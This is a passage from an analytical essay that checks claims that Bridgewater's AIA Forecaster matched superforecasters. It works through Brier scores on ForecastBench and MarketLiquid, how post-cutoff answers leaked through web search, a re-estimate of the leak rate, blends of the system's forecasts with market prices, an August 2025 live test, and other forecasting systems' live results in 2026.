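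Dominus calculates that on the 57 resolved questions, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the due-date price scored 0.1003. The superforecasters therefore did better than the market when judged against real outcomes. Alur and colleagues do not report the system's score on those 57 questions, so their report does not show whether it also did better.

### Good Judgment's objection to the human panel

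Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, argues in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench's human baseline is weak and is a "frozen July 2024 snapshot". The company was criticising the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 leaderboard, and only part of its criticism applies to the AIA comparison.

The age of the baseline matters less here than on the leaderboard, where new AI systems answer new questions. Hatch's article for Good Judgment, *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, calls for a contest with the same questions, start time, access to information and scoring rules. The AIA comparison used the same questions and scoring rules, but it was a retrospective test, so the start time and access to information differed.

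The complaint that the participants worked largely alone and with little time also applies here, although they had a group stage. Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which teams of forecasters beat individuals. Nobody has measured how much better a full team would have done on these questions, but an improvement of only 0.0034 would erase the system's lead on the main set.

Good Judgment also argues, in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, that AI systems have a built-in advantage on dataset questions, which come with long historical records, and that clients would never have hired superforecasters to predict a city's temperature next month. The company has an interest in directing attention to other kinds of question, but dataset questions do make up 85% of the items in the main comparison and account for all of the system's lead.

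## Checking for leaked answers and testing on other questions

When Alur and colleagues ran the AIA Forecaster on ForecastBench's July 2024 questions, many of the answers were already on the web. They set their search services to exclude anything published after the cutoff date. This filter works only if the service has an accurate date for each piece of text, and many pages change after publication.

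In one example, the authors asked a search service about shares in the fashion company Tapestry, with a cutoff of 21 July 2024. The reply included a price of about $108.72 as of 23 July 2025 and a statement that the price a year earlier "was likely lower". The service took this information from a box on the finance site TipRanks that always shows current data. The reply would almost settle a ForecastBench question on whether Tapestry's price would be higher on 21 July 2025 than a year before. It would be much less useful for predicting the price after seven or 30 days.

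Wikipedia causes the same problem because search services return the latest version of an article. A search for the chess player Arjun Erigaisi, with the same cutoff, returned the news that his rating had passed 2800 in December 2024.

The authors blocked ten pages that had often leaked later facts. Four are Wikipedia pages about chess, four record past weather in France and Guadeloupe, and two show share prices. All ten match types of dataset question, and the system's entire lead over the superforecasters comes from dataset questions. Blocking single pages does not stop similar pages on the same sites from leaking.

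### The estimate that 1.65% of search results leaked

To measure the remaining leaks, Alur and colleagues used a language model as a judge. It read what each search returned, along with any passages the forecasting model had cited, and flagged information from after the cutoff. The authors then checked 502 results by hand:

| | Leak | No leak |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 16 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 412 |

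They used this audit to correct the judge's count for the full set of 4,411 results, of which it had flagged 236:

1. In the audit, 16 of the 81 flagged results were real leaks, or about 20%. The same share of 236 flags is about 47 real leaks.
2. The judge caught 16 of the audit's 25 leaks, or 64%. If the 47 are 64% of all leaks, it missed about 26 more.
3. That makes about 73 leaks, or 1.65% of the 4,411 results.

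The second step probably gives too low a figure. Flagged results made up 16% of the audit but only 5% of the full set, so the audit underrepresented unflagged results, where missed leaks occur, and overstated the share of leaks the judge caught.

A safer method is to apply the audit's rate of missed leaks to the full set. In the audit, 9 of the 421 unflagged results (2.1%) contained leaks. At that rate, the judge would have missed about 89 leaks among the full set's 4,175 unflagged results. Adding the 47 it caught gives about 136 leaks, or 3.1% of all results, nearly twice the published estimate. Because this figure depends on only nine missed leaks, anything from about 2% to 5% is plausible.

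### From search results to questions

Even a low share of leaked results can affect many questions, because each forecast draws on several results and one leak may be enough to reveal the answer. If the 4,411 results cover the whole 498-question set, there are about nine per question. Randomly scattered leaks would then affect about 14% of questions at the published rate and 24% at the corrected rate. The true shares are likely to be lower, because several runs may find the same page, so leaks probably cluster on certain questions. Alur and colleagues do not report how many ForecastBench questions were affected.

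The authors report a leak rate for OSS-120b, the open-weight OpenAI model whose score on MarketLiquid they rejected. Leaks appeared in 17% of its searches and affected 57% of the questions. Its score of 0.1076 would have beaten the market price, but the authors call this apparent record "a mirage". The other models used the same pipeline, so the amount of leakage seems to depend on what a model searches for and how it uses the results. The authors give no MarketLiquid leak rate for o3, the model the system uses.

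The AIA Forecaster technical report tests whether leaked answers changed the system's score on ForecastBench. Without the supervisor or the final scaling, the system scored 0.1159. Removing everything the judge had flagged raised this to 0.1161. A second check, which the report calls the worst case, replaced the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five flags, and the score rose to 0.1166. The report concludes that leaks did not materially affect performance.

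Both checks depend on the judge, so neither covers leaks that the judge missed. The "worst case" also keeps the original forecast on any question with one to four flags. With 236 flags in all, at most 47 questions could have had five. Replacing one or two perfect forecasts with 50% would be enough to cause a rise of about 0.0007, so the check changed either very few forecasts or mostly bad ones. The starting score is also puzzling, because it is 0.0019 worse than the 0.1140 that the authors report elsewhere for what seems to be the same configuration. That difference is larger than the change from either check.

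A few leaks could create the system's lead. A leak that moves a forecast from 50% to near certainty improves the score on that item by 0.25. The lead of 0.0034 over 498 items totals about 1.7, which seven such leaks would produce. Hiding a statistically significant deficit would take about 18. Most leaks would improve the score by much less than 0.25, although one leaked page could help with several resolution dates of the same question. Undetected leaks could therefore easily explain why the system scored slightly better than the superforecasters, but they are less likely to explain why it came close to them.

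### MarketLiquid

Alur and colleagues built MarketLiquid from markets on a popular prediction platform, which they do not name. They chose markets on politics, economics, finance and technology that resolved between 2 April and 23 May 2025, and left out sports and weather. They also dropped markets that were open for less than a week or had fewer than 5,000 contracts traded. A language model turned each market's title and rules into a yes-or-no question.

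This left 322 markets, and the system forecast each one as of five dates, making 1,610 questions. For markets open longer than 91 days, the dates were 1, 7, 30, 60 and 90 days before the market ended. Shorter markets had dates closer together, including the opening day. Many of the forecasts therefore concern events only a few days away, and the five questions about each market share one outcome.

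The system scored 0.1258, which was better than o3 alone (0.1324) but about 14% worse than the market price (0.1106). The difference from the market price was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). On ForecastBench, the system had beaten a market price that was more than a week old, and some of the markets there may have had little trading.

The authors then took a weighted average of the system's forecast and the market price. The weights that gave the lowest Brier score were 0.33 for the system and 0.67 for the price. If the system forecasts 90% and the price is 60%, the blend is about 70%. The blend scored 0.106, better than either forecast alone. To avoid testing the weights on the data used to fit them, the authors scored each question using weights fitted to the others.

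A less accurate forecaster can improve a more accurate one if they make different errors. If the system has weight w and score S, and the market has score M, then:

blend's score = wS + (1 − w)M − w(1 − w)D

Here D is the average squared difference between the two forecasts. The published scores imply that D is about 0.043, so the system and the market typically differed by about 21 percentage points. If the market prices had been the true probabilities, the system would have trailed the market by the full 0.043. It trailed by only 0.015, so its disagreements with the market contained useful information.

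The 95% interval for the system's weight in the blend runs from 0.12 to 0.47, which also suggests that the system adds something to the market's forecasts. The interval may be too narrow if the authors resampled the five questions about each market separately. They report no significance test for the blend's improvement over the market.

### Whether the system saw the prices

The blend is more impressive if the system forecast without seeing market prices. Alur and colleagues do not say whether it saw prices on MarketLiquid. They probably withheld them, because the prompt used to write the questions included only titles and rules, and they withheld prices in a later live test on similar markets. If the system did see the prices, it would have done better by copying them.

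On ForecastBench's market questions, the system was given the market price. The best blend of its forecasts and the price gave the forecasts a weight of 0.87 and scored 0.079, worse than the 0.075 the forecasts scored alone. The authors conclude that the price adds no information to the system's forecasts. But those forecasts already took the price into account, and the authors' own experiment showed that supplying it improved the score. A fairer test would blend the price with forecasts made without it. The result is also very uncertain. With only 76 questions, the 95% interval for the price's weight runs from 0 to 0.58.

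### The live test of August 2025

A live test rules out leaks because nobody has yet published the answers. From 15 to 21 August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran the system each night on 250 open markets, drawn at random from about 1,500 that met MarketLiquid's conditions. They withheld market prices and blocked the largest prediction-market sites.

By 26 August, 64 of the markets had closed. The system scored 0.1002 on them and the market price scored 0.1111. The authors say 64 markets are too few to tell the two apart. If scores varied as much as the market's and the superforecasters' scores did on ForecastBench, the standard error would be about 0.016, larger than the system's lead of 0.011. Confirming a lead of that size would take more than 350 closed markets. All 64 also closed within 11 days of the forecast, so they provide no evidence about longer-range questions.

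For markets that were still open, the authors compared the forecasts with the market price instead of the outcome. The score over 1,750 forecasts was 0.0522, a typical difference of about 23 percentage points. The score measures agreement with the market rather than accuracy. A system that copied every price would get a perfect score of zero, and one that forecast better than the market would be penalised for differing from it. The authors argue that a skilled forecaster is unlikely to differ much from the market, but on MarketLiquid the system was useful because it differed. Many of these markets must have closed since, so Bridgewater could now score the same forecasts against outcomes.

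The Metaculus synthesis, which Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) dates to May 2026, rated the AIA report the most careful of the parity claims but judged that none of them had ruled out leaks or statistical noise. It also pointed out that the live test compared the system with market prices, not superforecasters.

### Later work from Bridgewater

Bridgewater could have tested the AIA Forecaster live against superforecasters soon after the report appeared. In *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds invited outside teams to enter from 9 November 2025, with a new round of 500 questions every two weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute does not name a Bridgewater system among the leading entries in its July 2026 results, but teams can enter anonymously, so Bridgewater may still have entered.

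*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same lab, does not settle the matter either. It addresses the contradictory answers that AI systems often give to related questions. A system might give a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The researchers trained a small model to read the reasoning behind such forecasts and reconcile them. On ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026, this improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138.

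The forecasts came from GPT-5.1 with a commercial search service, so the paper does not retest the AIA Forecaster. Yuan and colleagues filtered search results by the date a page was last updated as well as its publication date, which addresses the main cause of leaks in the earlier work. They also tried two of the AIA Forecaster's techniques on their own forecaster. Averaging ten runs improved its score by 6.6%, but Platt scaling made the score 1.7% worse.

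### Live results for other systems in 2026

The best evidence that AI can match superforecasters now comes from other systems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 comparison with superforecasters, the p-values were 0.41 for a system from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system is similar in design to the AIA Forecaster. It writes its own search queries and combines forecasts from several models, and another model then reads their reasoning and produces the final answer.

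The Institute cautions that its results may change as more questions resolve, and that its extrapolation from the 2024 human forecasts becomes less reliable over time. It considers the results more consistent with AI matching the human forecasters than with AI beating them.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. Good Judgment objects that nobody has established whether the top systems make independent forecasts or mainly combine market prices. Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price each had been shown and found that 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to doing so, and both did significantly better than the price when tested individually (p = 0.004 and 0.017).

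Metaculus's tournaments avoid the problem of old human forecasts, because professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson reports that in summer 2026 the professionals led the team of top bots by 0.26 points per question (two-sided p = 0.935), on a scale where zero means equal performance. That difference and p-value imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the result is compatible with a real advantage of six points for either side. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

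Metaculus puts the professionals' lead at only 1.25 points in spring 2026, down from 20.03 points (95% interval 11.41 to 28.63) in the second quarter of 2025. The o3 bot was among the best in that 2025 tournament, and the AIA Forecaster uses the same model. The 2026 results make it easier to believe that an AI system can match expert forecasters, but they do not confirm that a system using o3 had done so by 2025. The AIA Forecaster's search and averaging may have made up the difference, but only a live test could have shown whether they did.

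Open competitions also show rapid progress. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's Summer Cup on 20 August 2026, while the contest was still under way. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

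The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026, which would remove the need to extrapolate from 2024. It does not appear to have published any results by early December. In mid-November, Alexander was still citing the July analysis as the evidence for parity on ForecastBench.
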